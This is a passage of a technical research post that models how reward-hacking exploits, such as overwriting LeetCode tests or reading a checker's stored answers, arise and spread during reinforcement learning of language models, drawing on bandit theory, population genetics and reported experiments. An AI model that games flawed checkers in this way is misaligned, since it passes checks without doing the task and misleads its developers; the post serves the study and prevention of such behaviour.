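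The same variables give the waiting time before the exploit overtakes honest work. If each logit starts as the logarithm of its arm's share, v is 1,000 for the exploit and 10 for honest work, and the exploit overtakes when this difference of 990 reaches zero. If Z stayed at its initial value of 1, this would take 990/0.2 = 4,950 units. But Z rises to nearly 90 as the policy concentrates on honest work, so the wait is about 290,000 units. The exploit's share falls as low as 0.002% before recovering, and its rise from 10% to 90% takes only about 66 units.

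If honest work earned nothing, the exploit would take over after 500 to 600 units, so under this law competition multiplies the wait by about 500. When the exploit starts out very rare, the wait is approximately

t50 ≈ (0.8 × f0 × h0) / (6 × 0.2² × q0² × η),

where f0 and h0 are the starting shares of failure and honest work, 0.8 is honest work's lead over failure and 0.2 is the exploit's lead over honest work. Halving the exploit's starting share now quadruples the wait, whereas with two arms it only doubles it.

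A condition from Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, identifies what ends the decline. When the policy is nearly all on the second-best arm, the best arm gains on it only if the ratio of the best arm's share to the worst arm's is at least

(second-best reward − worst reward) / (2 × (best reward − second-best reward)).

With the present rewards, this ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2. Failures pull the average reward below 0.8, which gives honest work a positive advantage. Policy gradient weights that advantage by the probability of honest work, which is nearly 1. The exploit begins to gain only when it is twice as common as failure. In the paper's example, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting shares of 1%, 5% and 94%, policy gradient needed more than 7,000 iterations to move away from the second-best arm.

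*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020) named this sensitivity to the starting point the "softmax gravity well". *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) notes that the best action's probability can fall. Such a fall also weakens convergence guarantees. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) bounds the remaining shortfall in reward after t steps by 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has had so far. The roughly fiftyfold dip in the worked example makes that bound about 2,600 times weaker.

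Researchers in this literature treat the trap as a defect because they assume that the highest-reward arm is the one developers want. When that arm is an exploit, the trap protects honest solutions. Mei and Osband's remedy reduces the weight of updates from worse-than-average actions, so the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the starting ratio. By the same mathematics, the remedy would make an exploit take over sooner.

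The 290,000 units are not a realistic forecast. The LeetCode runs in *Steering RL Training* started with about as few exploits and switched to hacking within roughly 100 steps, although the model could solve some of the problems honestly. One likely reason is that a real run contains many prompts. On problems that the model never solves honestly, the exploit competes only with failed attempts, and once learned there, it can carry over to problems where honest solutions would otherwise hold it back.

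### Geodesic's simulations

Geodesic ran two versions of the three-arm model. The full-gradient version computes the exact average update, while the other draws a finite group of rollouts at each step and applies RLOO. All runs began with a low success rate but differed in how the remaining probability was initially split between honest work and the exploit.

With the full gradient, a policy that began with equal chances of honest work and the exploit went to the exploit. When the exploit was less likely at the start, the policy learned honest work first. But even where honest work dominated, the gradient pointed towards the exploit, so enough further training would reach it. Geodesic suggests that readers of its interactive version choose a start that favours honest work and then raise the number of steps. The trajectories then turn sharply towards the exploit.

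The sampled runs used small groups and a high learning rate, with many repeats from each of four starting points. From some starting points, identical settings led to a wide range of final policies, depending on which behaviours the first few groups contained. Some runs ended in the exploit even though full-gradient training from the same start avoided it for the same number of steps, because these runs sampled the exploit early and reinforced it. A favourable start therefore delays the exploit but does not rule it out, and sampling makes the length of the delay uncertain.

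Geodesic says these simulations don't prove that language models behave the same way. The guarantee that the highest-reward arm wins also assumes that each arm has its own softmax logit, and the post leaves open whether other parameterisations could settle permanently on a worse arm.

### When an over-rewarded answer attracts probability

A checker can give many wrong answers too much reward without any of them taking over. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) classify reward errors by their effect on the *true* reward, meaning the score a perfect checker would give. For softmax policies under exact gradients, they find that an answer attracts probability only if its reward exceeds the current average and it is not too improbable.

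An error that violates either condition is usually benign. The first condition can stop holding during training. Suppose the exploit in the worked example earned a reward of only 0.3. It would start well above the average reward of 0.08, but under the replicator law, honest solutions would raise the average past 0.3 after about 2.1 units. The exploit's share would peak at 0.13% and then decline permanently.

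A low starting probability gives much less lasting protection. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare answers barely affect training up to a time T, but the starting probability their proof requires shrinks like e^(−10T). Honest solutions need 8.3 units of time to reach a probability of one half. For an exploit whose reward is 1 too high, the theorem guarantees that the two policies stay within one percentage point over that time only if the exploit starts below roughly 10⁻³⁸. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real exploits may stay harmless for much longer. But the theorem doesn't show that an exploit starting at 0.1%, or even at one in a billion, is safe for a whole run.

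Reward errors can do harm in two ways. In the familiar case, a bad answer gets more reward than the best answer and eventually takes over. In the other, a bad answer is common from the start and gets less reward than the best answer but more than the average. The policy then moves to the bad answer and can stall there for a very long time, even though the reward ultimately favours the best one.

The beneficial reward errors are those that set a reward too low. If a middling answer is much more common than the best one, giving it a low reward keeps the policy from stalling on it. In an example from Shang and colleagues, the best answer had a reward of 1, a middling one 0.8 and the rest −1. The policy concentrated on the middling answer and stagnated. When they cut that answer's reward to −1, the policy moved straight to the best answer.

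In reward hacking, the exploit earns the highest reward, and honest work, with a reward of 0.8, is the middling answer on which the policy stalls. Giving honest work too little reward, for instance by using a checker that rejects many correct solutions, would remove the exploit's main competitor.

Shang and colleagues also tested the attraction to middling answers on a language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each carried two formatting constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only when the answer met both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could leave the model satisfying only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, the model tended to learn both under either reward. There were exceptions, including cases where the model quickly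 learned two constraints of very unequal difficulty under partial credit. The starting probabilities therefore help predict which answers will gain probability, but they don't determine it.

### The difficulty of the visible task

In Prime Intellect's runs with the planted word "silver", the model's reward was (1 − w) times the score on the visible writing task plus w if the text contained the word. The company varied the honest side of the competition by changing only how it scored the visible task, and kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same.

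| Scoring of the visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word spread earliest when the visible task was too hard for the model, somewhat later when the model had nothing left to gain on it, and latest when the visible score could improve gradually. Prime Intellect attributes this to "competing gradients". Each rollout carries little information, which limits how much the model can learn. On this account, a visible task that the model can still improve on takes up most of that limited learning, leaving the rest for the hidden reward.

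If texts with and without the word do equally well on the visible task, texts with the word beat the average reward by w(1 − q), where w is the bonus for the word and q is the share of texts that contain it. This advantage doesn't depend on how high the visible score is or how fast it rises. In plain policy gradient, visible scores therefore add noise to the word's growth but don't change its expected value. The reward formula thus doesn't imply that the exploit and honest solutions share a limited budget.

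The three-arm model doesn't fit the sweep either, because it treats the exploit as an alternative to honest work, while a text about exercise can meet every constraint and still mention silver. When a text can do both, a high average reward doesn't stop the exploit from taking over, since texts that mention silver can get that reward too. This is consistent with the early takeovers at visible scores of both 0 and 1.

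Variance explains the main contrast better. If the software divides by the standard deviation, any spread in visible scores shrinks the hidden reward's contribution. With equal weights and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the visible score, the contribution is 3.3 times smaller when 0.1% of texts contain the word and 1.4 times smaller when 1% do. This reduction disappears when every text gets the same visible score. In an example from Shang and colleagues, the slow run started with more reward variance than the fast one but stalled because its variance later collapsed. Variance before training is therefore a poor guide to when an exploit will take off.

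As with the forest-story runs, it is uncertain whether the software performed this division. If the runs used Adam, it could have a similar effect, because gradients from the visible task would increase Adam's running estimate of gradient size. Either mechanism would produce something like competition for a limited budget, but the cause would be the normalisation, not the small amount of information in a rollout.

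Alternatively, including the word "silver" may have lowered the visible score somewhat, giving it a smaller reward gap in some settings. One of Prime Intellect's experiments counts against this. It added a rule that no word may contain the letter "v", which "silver" breaks, and the word spread more readily. The company thinks the rule capped the visible score and left the hidden reward as the only way to improve. A flatter visible score would also mean less variance, so this result doesn't decide between the two explanations.

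The evidence supports the broad pattern more than the exact order. The company reports no repeats of these runs. In a separate experiment on system prompts, a run without a system message took 64 steps. If its settings matched those of the 58-step run, this suggests that a six-step difference can arise by chance. The order of the two slowest runs also doesn't fit a simple account based on competing gradients, since the visible score rose by 0.28 in the 58-step run and by only 0.18 in the 77-step run.

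All-or-nothing scoring helped the model learn both constraints in Shang and colleagues' experiment, but in Prime Intellect's experiment the exploit took over fastest under this scoring. The results are compatible because a strict reward works well if the model sometimes earns it honestly, but if it never does, the exploit has no honest solutions to compete with.

### Clonal interference

Biologists call a similar delay *clonal interference*. In an asexual population, offspring inherit the whole genome of one parent, so beneficial mutations that arise in different individuals cannot be combined by mating. Their lineages compete, and each slows the other's spread. According to *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, which followed one mutation in the bacterium *E. coli*, even the eventual winner can be slowed markedly, because the rivals that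 become common tend to be strong ones. In that population, the mutation was absent from 51 clones sampled at generation 500, but present in 14 of 31 at generation 1,000 and 29 of 30 at generation 1,500.

For behaviours that exclude each other on the same prompt, the comparison with competing mutations is exact under the replicator law. In the worked example, a strong rival slows the exploit's spread by raising the average reward, just as a strong rival slows a beneficial mutation by raising average fitness. *Experimental evolution and genome sequencing reveal variation in levels of clonal interference* reports that variants with larger benefits are more likely to win, as the exploit does here.

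The comparison is weaker for behaviours that a single answer can combine. *Application of simultaneous selective pressures slows adaptation* found that populations adapt more slowly under several pressures at once, similar to how the planted word "silver" spread more slowly alongside a task on which the model was still improving. But the paper attributes the slowing to separate lineages, each with its own beneficial mutation. A text that contains "silver" and also follows the instructions is more like one lineage with both mutations, and modelling that case requires the newer theory of clones with several beneficial mutations.

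Ordinary softmax training also differs from biological evolution, where a clone fitter than the population average increases in expectation. In training, a rare exploit can decline for most of the time that honest solutions are improving, even if it has the highest reward.

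## Waiting for the first exploit rollouts

The growth laws describe the average update, as if every batch contained its exact fraction of exploits. At a share of 0.001%, a batch of 256 rollouts contains 0.00256 exploits on average, but a real batch contains a whole number, almost always zero. Training has no exploit to reinforce until the first one appears. Population geneticists worked out the corresponding problem for new mutations in the 1920s, and part of their answer also applies to training.

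### The survival of a single mutant

Suppose one individual in a large population carries a mutation with advantage s, meaning that it leaves 1 + s offspring on average while everyone else leaves one. Its actual number of offspring is random and can be zero. According to *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* (Charlesworth, 2022), R. A. Fisher was the first to treat a new mutation as a branching process, in which each carrier independently leaves a random number of offspring. J. B. S. Haldane extended the calculation in 1927.

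Let x be the probability that the mutant's line eventually dies out. If the mutant leaves k offspring, all k of their lines have to die out, which has probability xᵏ. Averaging over k gives

x = p0 + p1 x + p2 x² + …,

where pk is the probability of leaving k offspring. If offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for rare independent events, the right-hand side is e^((1+s)(x−1)). Writing S = 1 − x for the chance of survival and taking logarithms gives ln(1 − S) = −(1 + s)S. For small S, the left side is about −S − S²/2, so S ≈ 2s.

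With s = 0.1, the mutant leaves no offspring with probability e^(−1.1), or 33%. Haldane's approximation, 2s, gives a 20% chance of lasting survival, while the exact solution is 17.6%. Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, extends the approximation to 2s − 8s²/3 + 28s³/9, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. A mutation with a 10% advantage is therefore lost more than four times out of five, however large the population is.

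Chance eliminates the mutant more often when offspring numbers are more unequal. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives the general rule for the mutant's survival chance as 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in offspring number. In one of Bürger's examples with s = 0.1, raising the variance from about the mean to five times the mean lowers the survival chance from 18% to 4%.

These results are for a single new mutant. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, found the chance that a variant takes over a finite population from any starting frequency p. For N individuals with one copy of the gene each, his formula becomes

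u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

A new mutant has p = 1/N. In a population of 1,000 with s = 0.1, the formula gives it an 18.1% chance of takeover, and the exact value is 17.6%. When Ns is large, the denominator is close to 1, so for a given s the result depends only on Np, the number of copies already present. Five copies give a 63% chance of takeover, ten give 86%, and fifty make it practically certain. A variant already present in many copies is therefore unlikely to be lost by chance, as most new mutations are. A variant becomes established at around 1/(2s) copies, which is five here, and the growth equations describe its rise well from then on.

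### The wait and the sweep

If each of N individuals acquires the beneficial mutation with probability U per generation, new mutants appear at a rate of NU. Only a fraction S survive, so successful mutants appear at a rate of NUS. McCandlish and Stoltzfus observe in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation* that many models of evolution multiply these two factors. The simulations in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* also use both factors, but apply them in turn. They draw a random waiting time for the next beneficial mutation, then keep the mutation with Kimura's probability. If the mutation is lost, time has passed but the population is unchanged.

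With N = 256, U = 0.001% and s = 0.1, a mutant appears every 391 generations on average, but a successful one appears only every 2,200. Its sweep from one copy to half the population then takes only about ln(N)/s, or 55 generations, under the replicator law with s in place of ηΔ.

Stephan (2025), in *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, gives the time for a beneficial mutation to spread from one copy to all but one as 2 ln(N)/s, where N is the population size and s is the mutation's selective advantage. This is 198 generations for N = 20,000 and s = 0.1. A 1924 table reprinted in Haldane's *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990) shows that a variant with an advantage of 0.1% takes 6,921 generations to rise from 0.001% to 1% of the population, which is 60% of the time it takes to rise from 0.001% to 50%.

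### What carries over to training

The chance that a batch of N rollouts contains at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − q)^N,

or about Nq when Nq is small, and the mean wait for the first exploit is then about 1/(Nq) steps. With N = 256 and q0 = 0.001%, this is 391 steps, the same as the wait for a mutant above. While Nq0 is far below 1, the starting share acts like a mutation rate. Once Nq0 is well above 1, the exploit is in nearly every batch from the start, like a variant that is already present in many copies.

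The number of steps before a run first samples an exploit varies widely around the mean of 391. Half of all runs would sample one by step 271 and 5% within the first 20 steps, but another 5% would not have sampled one after 1,170 steps.

At the starting share of exploit rollouts in *Steering RL Training*, where the LeetCode tests could be overwritten, the first exploit appears after a mean of only 5 steps with batches of 256. The switch to hacking came after 80 to 100 steps, so nearly all of that time was growth after the first exploit.

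The formula treats rollouts as independent draws with the same q, but in practice q is higher for some prompts than for others. Suppose q averages 0.1% across prompts and a batch consists of 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each. If q is the same for every prompt, 23% of batches contain an exploit. If q is 10% for 1% of prompts and zero for the rest, only 12% of batches contain an exploit, but those batches contain two on average. Concentrating the exploit on a few prompts therefore delays the first exploit rollout on average, but makes it more likely that others appear in the same batch.

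Drawing more samples also helps little when a behaviour is extremely rare. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol programming problems with several hundred distinct correct solutions on average. They sampled 512 answers per problem and found between one and four of those solutions. The model's probability of producing most of the others was too low for hundreds of attempts to reveal them.

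Haldane's factor of 2s does not apply to training, because an exploit that goes unsampled keeps its probability. The probability of establishment has to be redefined as the chance that the exploit takes over before the training budget runs out, or before another behaviour crowds it out. Both chances depend on how much the policy changes each time the exploit is sampled.

### A stepwise model

The following model is illustrative and isn't fitted to any run. It assumes that each sampled exploit, or hit, multiplies the exploit's odds by e^J, which adds J to the log-odds, and that nothing changes between hits. The learning rate and batch size affect J, but here we take J as given.

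After k hits, a rare exploit has a share of q0e^(kJ), and the next hit takes 1/(Nq0e^(kJ)) steps on average. Each wait is shorter than the one before by a factor of e^(−J). Adding them all up gives a geometric series, and the expected time to takeover is

1 / (Nq0(1 − e^(−J))).

The series is infinite, whereas a real takeover needs a finite number of hits, but the late waits are so short that they add little to the total.

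The waits are independent, and each has a standard deviation about equal to its mean. Adding their variances and dividing the resulting standard deviation by the expected total gives the coefficient of variation, which measures the spread between repeated runs relative to their average:

√((1 − e^(−J)) / (1 + e^(−J))) = √tanh(J/2).

The table compares two jump sizes for N = 256 and q0 = 0.001%.

| | J = 0.1 | J = 1 |
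|---|---|---|
| Increase in the odds per hit | 11% | 172% |
| Hits needed to reach a share of one half | 116 | 12 |
| Mean wait for the first hit | 391 steps | 391 steps |
| Mean time to takeover | 4,100 steps | 620 steps |
| Coefficient of variation | 22% | 68% |
| Range that contains the middle 90% of runs | 2,800 to 5,800 steps | 160 to 1,400 steps |
| Runs with a takeover by step 1,000 | fewer than one in a million | 85% |

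With small jumps, the onset comes later, but its timing varies less between runs relative to its mean. The total wait is then a sum of many waits of similar length, so unusually short and long ones largely cancel out. With large jumps, the onset comes earlier and its relative variation is greater, because a few waits make up most of the total. When J = 1, the wait for the first hit accounts for 63% of the mean total wait and 86% of its variance, compared with 10% and 18% when J = 0.1.

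Neither N nor q0 appears in the coefficient of variation. If J stays the same, an exploit that starts out ten times rarer takes ten times as long, but the relative spread between runs does not change. A wide relative spread therefore indicates large jumps rather than a rare exploit. The coefficient of variation also determines how many runs an experimenter needs. Estimating the mean onset with a standard error of 10% takes about 5 runs with J = 0.1 and about 46 with J = 1.

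On average, the log-odds in this model rise by NqJ per step. This is proportional to q, as under the softmax law for a rare exploit, so the model is effectively the softmax law with random sampling included. Random sampling also lengthens the average delay. The smooth equation predicts 3,900 steps for J = 0.1 and 391 for J = 1, while the stepwise model gives 4,100 and 620. The smooth equation underestimates the delay because it lets the exploit grow from fractions of a hit before any hit has occurred.

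#### Running out of time

A training run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each produces 51,200 rollouts. With q0 = 0.001%, the chance that at least one of them is an exploit is 40%. But even with J = 1, only about 10% of runs would reach a takeover by step 200. In most runs that sampled the exploit, it would still be rare at the end, and a developer would see one or two odd rollouts in an otherwise clean log. Under the same model, about half of the runs that continue to step 500 would have a takeover, so a clean short run is poor evidence that a longer one will stay clean.

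The method d'Aliberti and colleagues propose for preserving varied solutions would change this calculation. It stores one verified example of each distinct solution and keeps training on these examples with equal weight, so the model trains as much on a solution found once as on one found many times. They tested it on correct solutions. If the checker also accepted an exploit, the method would presumably store that too, and the exploit's growth would no longer depend on sampling it again. With J = 0.1, about 3,700 of the 4,100 steps come after the first hit, and the method could eliminate many of those steps.

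#### Being crowded out

An exploit can also lose ground while it goes unsampled. As honest solutions improve under ordinary gradient ascent, a rare exploit's share can shrink even though it pays more. Suppose this lowers its log-odds by c per step. If the exploit is never reinforced, the expected number of hits over the whole of an endless run is only Nq0/c, and the chance that it never appears at all is

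e^(−Nq0/c).

With N = 256, q0 = 0.001% and c = 0.01, the chance of never sampling the exploit is 77%. The exploit's probability never reaches zero, but it falls so fast that training usually never samples the exploit. This is close to the extinction of a mutant, except that it lasts only while the probability keeps falling. If honest solutions stop improving, c can fall to zero, and training can then still sample the exploit.

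Hits counteract the decline. The log-odds rise on average only if NqJ is greater than c, so the exploit must reach a share of c/(NJ) before we can expect it to keep growing. This threshold is the closest counterpart in training to establishment. In the example, it is 0.004% for J = 1, which two hits in quick succession are enough to reach. For J = 0.1 it is 0.04%, which takes at least 37 hits to reach, while the expected number without reinforcement is about 0.25. Under this kind of competition, small jumps nearly always prevent a rare exploit from taking off while the decline lasts, rather than just delaying it.

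### Estimating a share too small to sample

All these predictions depend on q0, which direct sampling can estimate only if some samples contain exploits. If none of n samples do, the 95% upper limit on the share is about 3/n. After 10,000 samples with no exploits, the share could still be 0.03%. At that share, a batch of 256 would contain an exploit about every 13 steps.

Ruling out the exploit for a whole run takes many more samples. For the chance of even one hit in 51,200 rollouts to be below 5%, the exploit's share must be below about one in a million. Showing this by direct sampling takes about three million samples with no exploit, roughly 60 times as many rollouts as the run itself. This ratio is the same for a run of any length.

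*Importance sampling* is a way to get an estimate from fewer samples. It makes the rare event common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, applied it to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A second model, the donor, supplies the opening words of a line of reasoning that tends to lead to an exploit. The model under study continues from there. Each attempt that ends in an exploit then counts with a weight of

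(probability that the studied model would write this opening) / (probability that the donor would write it),

and every other attempt counts as zero. The average over all attempts is the estimate of q.

Suppose the donor begins half of its answers with a remark about bypassing the tests, while the studied model would do so once in 100,000 answers. Suppose that after this remark, the studied model exploits the tests 20% of the time. Out of 100 attempts with donor openings, about ten end in an exploit, each with a weight of 0.00001/0.5. The estimated exploit rate is therefore two in a million, which matches the true rate of 0.00001 × 0.2. Finding ten such exploits by direct sampling would take about five million attempts.

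The estimate is correct on average as long as the donor can produce every opening that the studied model can. But if the donor hardly ever writes the openings that lead to exploits, nearly every estimate will be far too low, and a very rare, enormous one will bring the average up to the correct value.

#### EleutherAI's experiment

EleutherAI generated about 1,200 programming problems with 26 kinds of planted loophole. For example, one checker accepts any solution that has a magic string in a comment, and another leaves the expected answers where the submitted code can read them. Every problem comes with a hint about its loophole and a second, secure checker. A solution counts as an exploit if it passes the flawed checker and fails the secure one.

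EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of exploits and tested it on other kinds of loophole. The training used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, rather than reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests the estimates but not the waiting times.

The donor was another copy of GPT-OSS-20b, which EleutherAI fine-tuned on exploit solutions without reasoning. When allowed to reason, it produced exploits in about 34% of cases. Because the fine-tuning did not train the reasoning directly, the donor's reasoning style stayed close to the studied model's. At the start of training, the studied model assigned five-word openings from this donor a typical probability of about one in seven million, and 4.1% of attempts that began with them ended in exploits. Openings written by the language model Claude were several hundred thousand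 times less probable and led to exploits in 0.5% of attempts.

To check the estimates, EleutherAI also measured the exploit share directly, with up to 64 answers per problem.

| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Directly measured share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 90,000 times too low |
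| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 140% | 35% | 4 times too high |
| 228 | 110% | 61% | 1.7 times too high |

Importance sampling fails in the range where it is needed. At checkpoint 1, its estimate of the exploit share implies a wait of 1.3 million steps for the first exploit in batches of 256, while the directly measured share implies 13 steps. A developer who relied on the estimate would have declared the loophole harmless. The direct measurement is rough, since it rests on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but that is enough to rule out the estimated share of three in a billion.

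The errors are also erratic. The estimate rose by a factor of more than 10,000 between checkpoints 1 and 6, then fell by a factor of 1,000 by checkpoint 15, while the true share rose throughout. Each early estimate typically depended on between one and ten successful attempts, whose weights differed enormously. Later in training, the same instability produced estimated probabilities above 100%.

EleutherAI found that the estimates were low mainly because the donor's openings discuss exploits from the first few words, and so almost completely miss exploits that the model seems to write by accident. It read the reasoning behind the exploits that occurred without any donor. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning for 62.5% of these exploits contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, this had fallen to 16.7%. Most early exploits looked accidental, because the model reasoned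 about the problem in an ordinary way and happened to write code that passed the flawed checker.

In reinforcement learning, a checker rewards an accidental exploit as much as a deliberate one, so the q0 in the waiting-time formulas has to include both. But an accidental exploit may teach the model less about how to repeat the exploit on other problems, in which case its J would be smaller. The experiment can't show whether that happens, since it involved no reinforcement learning.

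The estimates were more accurate for four kinds of loophole that are hard to exploit by accident, such as one that requires the code to inspect the checker's variables. Direct sampling found no exploits of these kinds before checkpoint 25, when the estimate was 0.08% and the measured share was 0.10%. EleutherAI cautions that this may only reflect a general improvement in the estimates around then. But across all kinds of loophole, the estimate at checkpoint 25 was still 35 times too low, which suggests that the method works better when exploits need deliberate planning. By checkpoint 44, the estimate for these four kinds was too low again, by a factor of five.

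#### The trend in the estimates

Even a badly biased estimate could be useful if it rises before the exploit becomes visible. EleutherAI therefore tried to predict, from the first few checkpoints, which kinds of exploit would later exceed a share of 10%. It scored each kind by the slope of the importance-sampling estimate over training. It measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the exploit emerged has a higher score than a randomly chosen case where it did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

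The slopes reached an AUC of 0.90 at the earliest cutoff and 1.00 at the next. A simpler method, which tracked the probability of example exploits written directly after the prompt, stayed between 0.45 and 0.50. Openings from a donor model from a different family reached 0.82 at the later cutoff.

The test was easy, as EleutherAI acknowledges. It had only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative ones came from models trained on other material that contained no exploits. The slopes were therefore mostly used to distinguish a model that was learning to exploit checkers from models that were not. In a real run, they would have to be used to predict which of many loopholes the same model will come to exploit, and only two of the negative cases resemble that.

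The donor also has to learn from examples of the exploit. If the developers already know about a loophole, closing it is usually more useful than training a donor. They have no examples of exploits they don't know about, so the method can help with those only if openings learned from known exploits also lead to unknown ones.

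## Lock-in on whatever was sampled first

In policy-gradient training, the policy generates its own data. When an update makes a behaviour more likely, the next batch contains more examples of it and fewer of everything else, so training reinforces it again and seldom tests the alternatives. This feedback can produce *lock-in*, where a run settles on one behaviour because early samples favoured it, even if another would have earned more reward. Lock-in can prevent a run from learning an exploit, or make an exploit persist when honest work would earn more reward.

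### Baselines with equal variance

The strength of the feedback depends partly on the baseline. Subtracting the same baseline from every arm's reward leaves the average update unchanged and is usually meant to reduce variance. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that the choice of baseline can also determine whether a run locks in, even when the variance is the same.

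The experiment used a three-armed bandit with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy initially chose the best arm 0.6% of the time, the middle arm 12% and the worthless arm 88%. The experiment trained the policy 15 times for each baseline, using a natural gradient estimated from sampled arms. The variance of the update is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at b*, so baselines of b* + ½ and b* − ½ give equal variance.

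| Baseline | Outcome of the 15 runs |
|---|---|
| b* − ½ | quickly settled on one arm, in some runs the 0.7 arm |
| b* (lowest variance) | some runs settled on the 0.7 arm |
| b* + ½ | all reached the best arm |
| The policy's expected reward | all reached the best arm, some of them slowly |

Drawing arm a changes its logit by η(r(a) − b)/π(a), where r(a) is its reward, b the baseline and π(a) its probability. If the baseline is below the arm's reward, drawing the arm makes it more likely, even if another arm has a much higher reward. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. If the baseline is above the arm's reward, drawing the arm shifts probability to the other arms.

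The lowest-variance baseline, b*, can be committal too. For the natural gradient, b* averages the rewards with weight 1/π(a) on each arm, so the rarest arms count most. In this bandit, b* drops below 0.7 once the worthless arm is less than 2.3 times as common as the best one. From then on, every draw of the 0.7 arm reinforces it. Chung and colleagues proved that b* can lead to permanent failure in such a bandit, while a higher-variance baseline guarantees success.

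Another experiment used two arms with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, so even the worthless arm's reward exceeded the baseline. Out of 100 runs of 200 steps, 5%, 14% or 22% locked onto the worthless arm, with the share rising as the step size increased.

The three-armed bandit can model reward hacking if the 0.7 arm is an exploit that collects partial credit and the best arm is a complete solution that the model rarely produces. A committal baseline can then lock the policy into the exploit, even though the complete solution earns a higher reward. If the exploit is instead the rare arm with the highest reward, the same baseline can prevent the policy from settling on it. GRPO's baseline, the group mean, estimates the policy's expected reward, and the expected reward was one of the safe baselines in these runs.

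### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, define a measure of how strongly an algorithm reacts to its own samples. Suppose that the policy draws arm a at every step for ever, and let ε(t) be the combined probability of all the other arms after t steps. The *committal rate* κ is the largest power at which ε(t) shrinks like 1/t^κ, or formally

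κ = sup {α ≥ 0 : t^α ε(t) stays bounded as t grows}.

If ε(t) stays constant, κ is 0. If it falls like 1/t², κ is 2, and if it falls exponentially, κ is infinite.

The chance that the policy really does draw arm a every time is the infinite product

(1 − ε(1)) (1 − ε(2)) (1 − ε(3)) …

If every factor is positive, the product is above zero exactly when the sum of all the ε(t) is finite. With ε(t) = 1/(t + 1), the chance that the first T draws are all arm a is 1/(T + 1), which goes to zero. With ε(t) = 1/(t + 1)², the product converges to one half, so half of all runs never try another arm. The sum of 1/t^κ is finite whenever κ is above 1, so an algorithm with a committal rate above 1 on an inferior arm can fail permanently.

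Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that an algorithm is certain to converge to the best arm only if its rate on every inferior arm is at most 1. This condition isn't sufficient, since an algorithm that never changes the policy has a rate of 0 and doesn't converge to the best arm.

When rewards are fixed and positive and there is no baseline, each natural-gradient update raises the drawn arm's logit by at least ηr, where r is that arm's reward. If the same arm keeps being drawn, the probability ε of drawing any other arm shrinks exponentially, so the committal rate is infinite. Even the worst arm therefore has some chance of becoming the permanent choice.

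Under the ordinary softmax gradient, a draw raises the sampled arm's logit by only ηrε, so the steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain. With two arms, the other logit falls by the same amount, which gives dε/dt ≈ −2ηrε² and so ε ≈ 1/(2ηrt). The committal rate is exactly 1 and the infinite product is zero, so the policy is certain to try the other arm again. The same small gradient that makes a rare exploit grow slowly also keeps its probability from falling so fast that the policy might never sample it again.

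With exact gradients, the natural gradient converges exponentially fast, while the softmax gradient converges only at a rate of 1/t. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that when gradients are sampled, a broad class of algorithms with no outside information about which arm is best must either converge with certainty but no faster than 1/t, or converge faster with some chance of failure. A baseline set between the best and second-best rewards avoids this trade-off, because drawing an arm then raises its probability only if it is the best one. But choosing such a baseline requires knowing those rewards in advance.

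The paper uses this trade-off to explain why PPO, which many researchers interpret as an approximate natural gradient, gives such different results across random seeds. The explanation applies less directly to GRPO, whose group-mean baseline changes the committal rate.

### An exploit locked out, and one locked in

The same product gives the chance that a run never finds an exploit. Suppose the exploit starts at 0.1%, each batch has 256 rollouts, and reinforcement of honest work multiplies the exploit's odds by e^(−0.5), or 0.61, at every step. A natural gradient without a baseline would produce a steady fall of this kind. The first batch then contains 0.256 exploits on average, the second 0.155, and so on. The expected total over an endless run is

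0.256 / (1 − e^(−0.5)) = 0.65,

and the chance that no exploit ever appears is e^(−0.65), or 52%. (The formula e^(−Nq0/c) for being crowded out gives 60% here, because it treats the decline as continuous. The exploit's share then starts to fall during the first step, whereas in this calculation the first batch still has the full starting share.) About half of all runs never sample the exploit, however long they continue. Of the runs that do sample it, 94% do so within the first five steps.

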